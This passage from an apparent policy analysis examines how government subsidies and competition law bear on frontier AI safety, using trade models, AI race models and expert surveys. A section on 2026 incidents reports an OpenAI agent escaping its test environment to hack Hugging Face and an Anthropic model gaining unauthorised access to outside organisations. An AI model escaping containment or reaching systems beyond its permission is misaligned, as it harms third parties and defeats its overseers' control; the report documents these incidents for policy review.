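Ribera applies similar reasoning to safety. Infobae's *Ribera defiende una regulación europea de la IA* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 she called for "transparent and safe" AI governance based on competitive markets, in which developers are responsible for what they build. She worried about the power of a few digital companies, and about AI systems that grow on synthetic data until nobody controls them. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that she made the case again three days later.

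There is a good argument for her view. If several developers offer similar models, customers can leave an unreliable one, and one company's mistake doesn't affect everyone. A government can also regulate more firmly when it doesn't depend on a single supplier. The argument is strongest for flaws that customers notice and suffer from themselves.

The opposing argument is that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes a race to the bottom in which all developers would be better off if they all took more care, but each gains by moving first. He wants developers to test each other's models, report accidents to each other and share compute for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026)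 reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, Ribera's superior, has also called for slower development.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, which makes some kinds of cooperation risky. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies these rules to four ways developers might pause work after a model fails a safety test.

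| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| A developer pauses by its own choice | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor and pauses if any of them fails | Significant, though independent tests would help them argue for a full weighing |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

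A pause agreement might be found unlawful even after a full weighing. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves on the ground that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. It would probably also reject the argument from AI developers that a pause is justified because competition makes AI unsafe.

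The court's caution is understandable. If the leading developers agreed, whatever their motives, to hold back their next models, they could keep selling their current ones without worrying about a better rival. Sharing accident reports and test methods carries much less of this risk, and developers could do it without revealing prices or release dates. A pause is better left to governments, which can impose it on every developer and don't profit from the delay.

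US officials haven't taken a firm position on possible safety collaborations. Perlman reports that a senior official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about them before deciding whether they were a problem. Felstead thinks uncertainty alone can deter developers, and he proposes official guidance or legal protection for responsible cooperation. Any such protection would have to cover investors as well. Google and Amazon develop their own models and own part of Anthropic, so a safety agreement that gave them Anthropic's release plans could help them compete against it.

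## Economic models of subsidy competition between countries

Officials can establish that a government supported a developer and that a foreign rival lost business, but they can't observe what would have happened if neither country had paid anything. Economists use models to work this out from assumptions about how firms and governments behave. A reviewer can use a model to identify the direction of a harm and the facts it depends on, but not to measure the harm in a real case, because the model's figures are usually invented.

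*Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) presents the standard model of why a government would pay its firms to export, which looks like a gift to foreign buyers. In the model, firms in a market with few competitors earn unusually high profits, and a subsidy can move some of those profits from one country to another.

### When one government subsidises

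Suppose one firm in country A and one in country B make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking the other's output as given. The price in dollars is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs $40 to make.

If B's firm makes y units, A's firm earns the most by making (60 − y)/2 units, and the same rule applies to B's firm. Both rules hold only when each firm makes 20 units. The price is then $60, and each firm earns $20 on each of its 20 units, or $400.

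Now suppose A's government promises its firm $15 a unit before either firm chooses its output. The firm behaves as if its cost were $25 a unit, so its best output rises to (75 − y)/2. Each firm is producing its best output given the other's when A's firm makes 30 units and B's makes 15, at a price of $55. A's firm earns $900, including $450 from taxpayers. Subtracting the subsidy leaves country A with $450, $50 more than before, while the profit of B's firm falls to $225.

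The subsidy only moves money from A's taxpayers to A's firm. Country A gains because B's firm cuts its output. A's firm couldn't get the same result by announcing that it would make 30 units. If B's firm believed the announcement and cut back to 15, A's firm would earn more by making 22.5, and B's managers know this. The government's promise of a subsidy makes the larger output believable, but only if the government commits first and can't easily back out.

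The best subsidy A can choose on its own is $15. At $30 A gains nothing, and above that it loses. If A's firm had no foreign competitor, A would lose money on any subsidy. Spencer and Brander's *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* reached similar conclusions about research subsidies, which are closer to what frontier developers receive.

### When both governments subsidise

B's government has the same incentive. If A pays a dollars a unit and B pays b, country A's profit after deducting the subsidy is

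(60 + 2a − b) × (60 − a − b) / 9

For any given b, this is largest when a = 15 − b/4. Since B follows the same rule, both governments end up paying $12.

| | Price | Total output | Left for A | Left for B | Buyers' gain | World's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | $60 | 40 | $400 | $400 | – | – |
| A alone pays $15 | $55 | 45 | $450 | $225 | $212.50 | $87.50 |
| Both pay $12 | $52 | 48 | $288 | $288 | $352 | $128 |

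Each country is $112 worse off than if neither subsidised, but neither can gain by stopping alone. Spencer and Brander (2008), in *Strategic Trade Policy*, describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In their example, Europe and the United States each earn 25 from aircraft exports if neither subsidises. If only one subsidises, it earns 35 and the other earns 5. If both subsidise, each earns 10.

In the model, the strategic externality of A's $15-a-unit subsidy is a $175 loss to country B. B's best reply is a subsidy of $11.25 a unit, which recovers only $28 of that loss and is smaller than the $15 B would have chosen if A had paid nothing. Governments in this model subsidise to capture profits, whether or not a rival has subsidised first. A subsidy in one country soon after a subsidy in another, as Evenett found in the trade data, therefore isn't necessarily retaliation.

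### Adding a harm outside the market

When both governments subsidise, buyers gain $352 and the two exporting countries lose $224 between them. The world gains the difference, $128, because without subsidies the firms held back output to keep the price high. Buyers valued the eight extra units at between $52 and $60 each, and each unit cost only $40 to make.

Suppose each unit also does some damage to people who neither make nor buy it. If the product were access to an AI model, criminals might use a small share of it to attack hospitals. The first 40 units do their damage with or without the subsidies, so a reviewer should count only the damage from the extra eight. The world still gains if the damage is less than $128 / 8 = $16 a unit, and loses if it is more. At $20 a unit, the extra units do $160 of damage, and the world is $32 worse off.

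An authority that checked only whether buyers paid more would approve these subsidies however much outside damage they caused, because the price falls from $60 to $52 in every case. Applying trade law can lead to the opposite mistake. When A subsidises alone, B's firm loses sales and profit, which is the kind of harm a WTO complaint addresses, but the world gains $87.50 if there is no outside damage. Neither test measures outside damage, which determines whether the subsidies leave the world better or worse off.

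The $16 figure depends on the assumption that damage grows with sales. A safety externality could work differently. If a subsidy led a developer to release a model before testing was complete, the damage might come from the early release and depend little on how many people bought access.

### Assumptions that could reverse the result

The case for a subsidy depends on firms choosing quantities. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) notes that earlier research showed the best policy depends on how firms compete. Suppose instead that firms choose prices and sell slightly different products. Each would sell 60 units if both charged $40. A firm loses two sales for every dollar it adds to its price and gains one for every dollar its rival adds. Without subsidies, both charge $60 and earn $800. If A's government pays its firm $15 a unit, the firm cuts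 its price to $52, but B's firm responds by charging $58. Each country is left with $648. A would do slightly better with a small export tax, which would encourage both firms to charge more.

While compute is scarce, the quantity version probably fits AI developers better than the price version. Developers publish prices, but they also book compute a year or more ahead, which limits how much they can sell.

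The standard version also assumes that all the profit stays in the country. If foreigners own 10% of A's firm, part of the extra profit goes abroad while taxpayers at home still bear the whole cost, so the $15 subsidy no longer leaves the country better off. Once foreigners own a quarter of the firm, no subsidy would. Gulf funds and other foreign investors hold shares in several leading AI developers. A government with such a developer might still subsidise it for security or jobs, but it couldn't rely on the profit-shifting argument.

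A small subsidy can have a large effect if the market has room for only one firm. Spencer and Brander give an example in which Airbus or Boeing would earn 50 from a new aircraft if it entered the market alone, but both would lose 5 if both entered. If Europe promises to pay Airbus 6, Airbus will profit from entering whatever Boeing does, so Boeing stays out and Europe captures a market worth 50 by spending 6. If the American government made the same promise to Boeing, both firms would enter and each side would lose 5.

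Like firms in this market, frontier AI developers spend heavily before they sell anything. But several have entered and kept investing despite losses, so the frontier AI market doesn't seem to be limited to one developer. Thresholds based on the size of the benefit could still mislead a reviewer, because a subsidy of 6 would look minor next to the 50 at stake.

### Products that gain value as more people use them

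Hashimzade and Sun study industries with network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Buyers don't consider the value their purchase adds for other users, so they buy too little, and a subsidy can correct this.

The model has two countries with one firm each. Only consumers in the home country buy the products, and the other country's firm exports to them. Each government chooses how much of its own firm's research costs to pay, and the home government can also tax or subsidise imports. The firms then choose their research spending and output.

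The outcome of subsidy competition depends mostly on how similar the products are. When they are fairly close substitutes, the exporting country loses and the home country gains. If network effects are also weak, the exporting country loses more than the home country gains. When network effects are strong and the products either barely compete or are useful together, both countries can end up better off than with no intervention. This is more likely if the research improves the product than if it makes production cheaper. For products that do compete, both countries gain only if the home government also subsidises imports, and few governments would want to do that for a foreign AI developer.

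In this model, unlike Brander and Spencer's, one government's subsidy leads the other to pay more. The increase can be modest. For example, with the paper's research-cost figure, moderately similar products and a medium network effect, a home subsidy covering 40% of research costs raises the exporter's best subsidy from about 4.5% to about 6.1%.

Hashimzade and Sun's model is more useful for raising questions about AI than for answering them, because they chose its numbers to illustrate possible patterns rather than estimating them from data, and their examples are chips and electric vehicles. Some AI models seem to have network effects. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and each one can make Qwen more useful to other developers. But DoorDash told Congress that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, which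 suggests that the effect is weak for some customers.

Two governments that subsidise competing chatbots are therefore probably in the first situation, where one country gains at the other's expense. A Dutch subsidy for chipmaking machines and an American one for AI models would be closer to the second, because the machines help make the chips that the models run on. A reviewer who knew only that both countries were subsidising "AI" couldn't tell these cases apart.

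### Who gains from cheaper compute and cheaper models

The two models of AI subsidies from earlier sections include only one government, but they help show where the money goes inside a country. In Qian and colleagues' model, the state pays a share of the developer's computing costs. The developer then charges its two business customers less to adapt its AI model, they supply more data, and their products improve. Consumers always gain, but they gain more than the state spends only if costs are low and the state's share isn't too high.

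In a simplified version of the model, the two firms don't take customers from each other. With one set of invented low costs, consumers gain $1.15 for each dollar the state spends when it pays 30% of the computing bill, $1.03 when it pays 50%, and $0.97 when it pays 60%. If computing costs three times as much, they gain only $0.68 per dollar even at 30%. Qian and colleagues report that Beijing pays up to 30% and Shenzhen up to 50%, so the two cities could get quite different results from similar programmes.

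This comparison leaves out company profits, which can also rise, so a subsidy that fails it might still be worthwhile. It also counts all consumers equally, wherever they live. If half the customers lived abroad, the 30% subsidy would return less than $0.58 per dollar to consumers in the country that paid for it. A government that cared mainly about its own consumers would spend less than is best for the world as a whole, while one trying to capture foreign profits might spend more.

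In Xu and colleagues' model, a per-use subsidy can lead the developer to abandon the low initial fee it charges to build loyalty from the deployer, the company that turns its AI model into a product. In the paper's numerical example, a subsidy of 0.5 per use can lead the developer to raise its initial fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy, more than twice as much as before. If the parameter for how much the deployer learns from experience is 0.185, use falls by about 40% in the first period and 5% in the second, and society is worse off even before counting the cost of the subsidy.

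However, with these figures the reversal happens only if the learning measure lies between about 0.180 and 0.187, out of a possible range of zero to about 0.255. Over most of that range the fee doesn't change and the deployer keeps the subsidy. This is partly because the model allows only two fees. A real developer could raise its price by a few per cent and capture some of the subsidy in many more cases. The model also assumes that the quality of the AI models is fixed, so it doesn't cover subsidies that pay for better models.

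### Whether subsidy rules make the world better off

Economists disagree about what international subsidy rules achieve. Spencer and Brander see the Prisoner's Dilemma as a reason for a treaty, because governments that would each lose by ending subsidies alone can all gain by ending them together. In the numerical example, each exporting country would regain its $112 under a ban.

The objection to a treaty between the two exporters is that buyers would lose $352. Without outside damage, the treaty would work much like a cartel, raising the price from $52 to $60 and leaving the world $128 worse off. In that case governments would be subsidising too little, since a subsidy of $30 a unit in both countries would bring the price down to cost.

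| Damage per unit | Effect of a ban on the world | Best subsidy for the world |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$128 | $30 |
| $8 | −$64 | $18 |
| $12 | −$32 | $12 |
| $16 | $0 | $6 |
| $20 | +$32 | $0 |

If the damage is $12, the two governments happen to choose the right subsidy without a treaty. If it is $16, a ban is no better than unrestrained competition, but a limit of $6 a unit would be better than both. A rule that allows some support can therefore work better than a ban or no rule at all, though negotiators would need to know roughly how large the damage was.

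The damage done by raising taxes strengthens the case for a ban. The two governments spend $576 between them to produce a world gain of $128. If each dollar of tax causes about 22 cents of damage elsewhere in the economy, for example by discouraging work, the damage cancels the gain. Governments that took this damage into account would pay less than $12, but they would still ignore the harm they do to each other.

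Grossman and Sykes (2025), in *International Discipline of Government Subsidies*, think the purpose of subsidy rules is to deal with harm that one country's subsidies do to others. They reject the idea that the rules exist to stop governments from wasting their own money, since other governments have little reason to care about that. But they also warn against rules that discourage subsidies with benefits abroad. Research subsidies are a good example, because a company often can't charge everyone who learns from its discoveries and so does too little research without support. Grossman and Sykes also point out that consumers in importing countries can benefit when exporting countries compete through subsidies.

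They add that governments also negotiate these rules for political reasons. A minister may care more about a factory closing at home than about a larger gain spread across millions of consumers. This could explain why exporting countries want rules even when the world overall would lose from them. A rule can therefore succeed politically without raising welfare as economists define it.

Most countries are buyers of frontier AI. A country without a leading developer benefits if the United States and China both subsidise theirs and the price of good models falls. But it is also exposed if those subsidies make accidents or misuse more likely. The WTO system gives such a country little help with these risks. Grossman and Sykes note that only governments can bring claims, and must show some injury to themselves. In practice this favours complaints about lost sales, even though buyers' gains may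 exceed those losses.

Governments could also restrain themselves without a treaty if they expected to face the same choice again. In the example, a government that breaks an informal truce gains $50 once, then loses $112 in every later round because the other side starts subsidising too. Keeping the truce is worthwhile if the next round matters at least 31% as much as the current one. If the subsidy stays hidden for three rounds, the figure rises to about 68%. Restraint is therefore much harder to sustain when governments are slow to report their AI subsidies or pay them through guarantees and local funds. It would be harder still if governments believed that one round of AI development could decide all the later ones.

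## Evidence on how subsidies affect AI safety

A reviewer who wants to count a safety externality against a subsidy has to show that the subsidy gives the developer resources it wouldn't otherwise have had, that those resources change how fast it works or how much care it takes, and that this change alters the chance or size of harm to other people. A reviewer who is 70% confident of each claim, given the ones before it, can be only about 34% confident of all three.

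The direction isn't obvious either. A developer could spend extra money on a faster release or on longer testing.

### From support to speed or care

The first link has the best evidence, because budgets and company accounts often show what support a developer received. But the amounts can be too small to matter at the frontier. Qian and colleagues put Shenzhen's compute subsidies at 500 million yuan a year (about $69 million), which would cover only about 15 hours of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

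Some support adds nothing because the project would happen anyway, as with the Czech data centre that is going ahead with or without a gigafactory contract. If developers are short of chips rather than money, a subsidy may just move chips from one developer to another. That would not increase the industry's total compute, but it might change which developer leads, which matters a great deal in the race models below.

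For the second link, there is much better evidence on speed than on care. Most of Anthropic's compute goes to training, research and its own use of Claude, so more compute would probably speed up development. But neither Global Trade Alert nor the OECD's database records what recipients spend on safety. A reviewer would have to ask the developer how long it tested each model before release, how much of its compute and staff it assigned to security, and whether outsiders tested the model. Comparing answers from before and after the subsidy would help, although there are few frontier developers and many other things change between models.

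The form of support could matter as much as the amount. A grant creates no debt payments, but the developer with the hypothetical guaranteed loan owes $700 million a year in interest and fees even if its next model is late. If the guarantee led the developer to borrow more than it otherwise would have, it could be under more pressure to release early.

### A race won by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which teams can get ahead by taking less care. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

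Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time. The team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

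s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

The equilibrium changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest ones take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

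| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A subsidy that brings a new developer into the race therefore usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

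The claim in the paper's abstract that danger grows as teams learn more about each other is a little too strong. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if each knows both.

Governments find it harder to restrain each other when support is hidden, which is a reason to disclose subsidies. The result on information doesn't necessarily count against disclosure, because a government can publish what it pays a developer without publishing how good the developer's next model is. But the two kinds of information aren't completely separate, since a rival could guess at a developer's progress from the size of its data centres.

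Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams into joint projects, though competition law limits how much private developers can cooperate. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which carelessness brings little advantage. A government could do this by attaching conditions to research grants.

The percentages do not estimate the real risk of an AI disaster, because they depend on invented values for capability and enmity. The model also assumes one race with one winner, whereas several frontier developers have repeatedly released new AI systems. The model's most useful lesson for a reviewer is that a subsidy's effect depends on the recipient's position relative to its rivals.

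### Funding the leader, a follower or safety work

The paper doesn't discuss subsidies, but its formula for the full-information case can show how subsidies might affect safety. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader's safety level is then 0.3, because if it took more care, the other team could drop its precautions and win.

| Subsidy | Lead afterwards | Chance of disaster |
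|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.2 of extra capability for the leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 for the follower | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 for each | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1.0 for the follower | 0.7, with the follower now ahead | 30% |
| Help that halves what precautions cost the leader in speed | 0.3 | 40% |

Subsidizing the leader lowers the risk because a developer with a bigger lead can take more care. A modest subsidy to the follower raises the risk. A very large subsidy to the follower can make the race safer, but only by making the follower the new clear leader. If two governments subsidize their own developers by the same amount, both spend money without changing the risk.

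In the two-team example, support for safety work reduces risk as long as it makes precautions cheaper. If a government pays for $100 million of safety research that a developer would have funded itself, the developer can spend that $100 million on something else. A follower could spend it on catching up, which would increase the risk. Publishing the results of publicly funded safety research would help. Cheaper precautions let the leader be more careful without helping the follower overtake it, because the follower threatens to win by taking no precautions at all. Publishing would also mean that the government didn't have to favour one company.

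*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a later model in which each developer divides its spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. A developer can therefore spend extra money on both.

When the developers are alike, the effect of compute prices depends on whether performance or safety grows faster with spending. If performance grows faster, higher prices make the outcome safer, so a subsidy that made compute cheaper for everyone would make it more dangerous. If safety grows at least as fast, higher prices don't help, and there is no safety argument against making compute cheaper. Reviewers can't determine from a theoretical model which case applies to frontier AI.

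The results for subsidies to a single developer are more favourable than the usual warnings about races suggest. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the probability of disaster as low as the government likes. When some developers are more productive than others, it is often safer to fund the most productive one. This partly agrees with the two-team example, but it puts safety in direct conflict with competition policy, because a huge subsidy to the strongest company is about the worst distortion an authority could find.

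Funding a cautious developer is less reliable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* defines a cautious developer as one that believes safety is harder to achieve than its competitors think. Subsidizing it typically improves safety if it is much more cautious than they are, but often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more cautious, probably because the subsidy intensifies competition more than it adds care. A reviewer shouldn't rely on a developer's reputation for caution alone, since most developers can point to some safety commitments that a rival lacks.

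Both models also leave out what other governments might do to stop a subsidised leader. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a "US National Project", in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and establish control over it worldwide, with a "light-touch" scenario, in which private companies keep developing AI with little regulation.

| Risk | US National Project | Light-touch |
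|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Mid |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher expect a national project to limit the spread of dangerous models but to start an arms race. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to build the capacity to halt frontier AI development. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and a national project involves far more than a subsidy. Their concern about war is still a good reason to doubt the simple advice to fund the leader, because a foreign government that fears permanent defeat may do more than subsidise its own developer. They also list how to measure America's lead as an open research question. A government that couldn't measure the lead would struggle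 to know whether its subsidy was making the race safer.

### The incidents of 2026

The models assume that powerful AI can harm outsiders when developers take too little care. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes two cases like this that leading developers disclosed in 2026. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

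Some developers slowed down afterwards. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests. In December the Russian news site Nakanune.ru reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by six weeks to improve its security and its alignment with human goals, and had introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed going further, with independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days after training for safety checks. The Nakanune.ru account is second-hand, so a reviewer should check the details with Anthropic.

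The incidents are good evidence for part of the third link. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in the tests, so they bore a safety externality in the ordinary sense. The delays show that the developers considered the problems serious enough to wait.

The disclosures don't justify blaming a subsidy for any of this. OpenAI and Anthropic raise most of their money from private investors. They probably benefit from state sales-tax exemptions for data centres, but a reviewer would have to show that without the exemptions the developers would have run these tests later, more carefully, or not at all, which the disclosures don't address.

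Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with poorer developers wouldn't show how subsidies affect safety either. Well-funded developers have more capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong. They may also test and disclose more. A company that never tested whether its model could hack would have no hacking incident to report, and its customers might discover the problem instead. Counting disclosed incidents per dollar of subsidy could therefore penalise the developers that test most thoroughly.

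Money may also help a developer delay a model. A loss-making developer depends on its investors to keep going during the delay, and one with a month's cash left couldn't postpone its only new product by six weeks. This is a reasonable argument for some support, but it doesn't show that subsidised developers do delay models. Anthropic could have been responding to regulators and customers, and another developer might use the same money to train sooner.

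A reviewer could test this by comparing written plans from before and after the subsidy. If a developer's board budgeted three months for testing in the earlier plan and two in the later one, that would be direct evidence of less care. If the board approved a delay only because the new money made it affordable, the subsidy would have improved safety. Either document would be better evidence about the second link than the incident itself.

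### What the EU is investigating

The EU's inquiries could produce some of this evidence, although they concern safety, not subsidies. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

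Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of the law. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who also oversees the gigafactories, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

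In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models that developers place on the market, while these incidents began in testing.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Newpost.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026) and the Cyprus News Agency's (ΚΥΠΕ) *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) both carry the Reuters version. They add little to the evidence because they rely on the same Bloomberg article, which was based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. That article describes a plan, so a reviewer shouldn't cite it as evidence that an investigation is open or that either company broke the law.

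If the proceedings go ahead, the AI Office could strengthen the evidence on care by establishing what precautions the developers took and whether they were adequate. The Office would have no particular reason to ask who paid for the compute, so a subsidy authority would need to match the Office's safety findings with its own information on funding.

### What 272 experts think about racing

Expert opinion can fill some gaps while direct evidence is scarce. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 participants completed all of them.

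For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Participants did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments added no new AI safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

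One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Without new safeguards, its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score in the main ranking.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
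|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 16.6% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. The interval measures variation among the experts who answered, not their accuracy. The ranking of risks also depends on the question. When all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five chosen most often.

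The percentages may be too high. Participants were specialists in AI risk without a known record of accurate forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the sample, which weakens its evidence on rivalry with China.

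The definition of catastrophe is also broad enough to include a race that ended in a $100 billion financial loss, even if nobody died. A reviewer can't add up the percentages for different risks, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

Even so, the study supports taking the safety externality seriously at the preliminary stage. Many informed people think racing could cause severe harm, and their reasoning matches Felstead's argument about a race to the bottom. The experts considered governments and developers of general-purpose models the most responsible for dealing with AI risks, and users and the wider public the most vulnerable to them.

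The researchers didn't ask what a particular subsidy would do, so a reviewer can't use the study to predict its effects. The fall from 16.6% to 7% doesn't measure the benefit of refusing support either, because the researchers deliberately left the safeguards vague. Participants may have imagined stricter testing, an international treaty, or even public money for safety research. The figures also don't measure the damage caused by each extra sale, which in the earlier trade example had to exceed $16 before the subsidies did more harm than good.

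A reviewer could learn more from experts by giving them the terms of an actual measure. For the hypothetical guarantee, the experts could estimate the developer's release date, its spending on security and the chance of a serious incident, with and without the guarantee. The panel could include forecasters with good records, and officials could check its predictions of the release date and security spending within a year or two.

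## Methods for weighing price and non-price harms in a first review

Officials have to decide within weeks whether a measure deserves an in-depth investigation. They can estimate the value of a guarantee from interest rates, but no market sets a price for the theft of a model or an arms race. They can use several methods to compare such harms with those that have prices.

| Method | What officials need to know | How it goes wrong |
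|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The size of the benefit | Small measures that could do great harm go through |
| Presumption | The form or aim of the support | Governments redesign or relabel their support |
| Warning signs | Facts in the application and public records | Nobody knows how many signs are too many |
| Scoring | A rating and a weight for each harm | The choice of weights decides the result |
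| Cost-benefit analysis | A money value and a probability for every effect | Guesses look like measurements |
| Break-even analysis | A money value for every effect, but no probability for the disaster | The answer can be too small for anyone to judge |
| Referral to a security or safety body | Which cases are beyond the officials' own expertise | Delay, secrecy and excessive caution |

### Warning signs and scores

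A list of warning signs can cover more kinds of harm than a threshold based on the size of the benefit. For frontier AI, the list might include secret terms, eligibility for only one developer, work on automated hacking, payments tied to a release date, and a lack of outside testing. Officials could check most of these in a day or two.

Almost any support for a leading developer would show at least one of these signs, so investigating whenever one appears would mean investigating nearly everything. Requiring four signs could miss a grant for hacking research. It would be better to let any of the most serious signs trigger an investigation on its own.

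Scoring is meant to solve this problem by adding up ratings. In this invented example, officials rate two measures from 1 to 5 for each harm.

| Measure | Distortion | Strategic harm | Safety | Total | Total with safety counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion guaranteed loan for ordinary data centres | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| $50 million grant for research into automated hacking | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

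The loan looks worse if all three harms count equally, and the grant looks worse if safety counts twice. Officials can't tell from the ratings which weighting is right. Adding the ratings also lets a low one for distortion offset a high one for safety, even though healthy competition between developers doesn't help a hospital that loses its records. Officials could avoid this by investigating any measure that gets a 5 for any harm, whatever its total.

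### Judging a subsidy by its aim and its effects abroad

WTO law mostly ignores why a government pays a subsidy. Hoekman and Nelson (2020), in *Rethinking International Subsidy Rules*, want to change that. Under their approach, the government first states the problem it wants to solve. Analysts then rank the possible measures by what each would achieve and cost, including effects on other countries, and look for the best feasible one. The subsidy's size matters too, because too large a subsidy can leave a country worse off than no subsidy.

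The first step might already raise doubts about the hypothetical guarantee. If the developer's data centres would be profitable, private lenders should be willing to finance them, so the government has to explain why they won't do so on terms that let the project go ahead. Hoekman and Nelson make the same point about the "infant industry" argument that young firms need help until they can compete. The government could give a good answer if the developer's research helps many people who will never pay for it, but a grant for published research would address that problem more directly than a guarantee for data centres.

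Hoekman, Nelson and the trade lawyer Petros Mavroidis later suggested, in their book *Non-economic Objectives, Globalisation and Multilateral Trade Cooperation*, replacing fixed prohibitions with presumptions that either side can rebut, so that a subsidy's aim could determine who has to prove what. Export subsidies and local-content rules would start with a presumption against them. Subsidies for certain agreed aims would start with a presumption in their favour, and a complaining state would have to show that a different or smaller measure would achieve the aim with less harm to trade. For everything in between, both sides would have to make their case.

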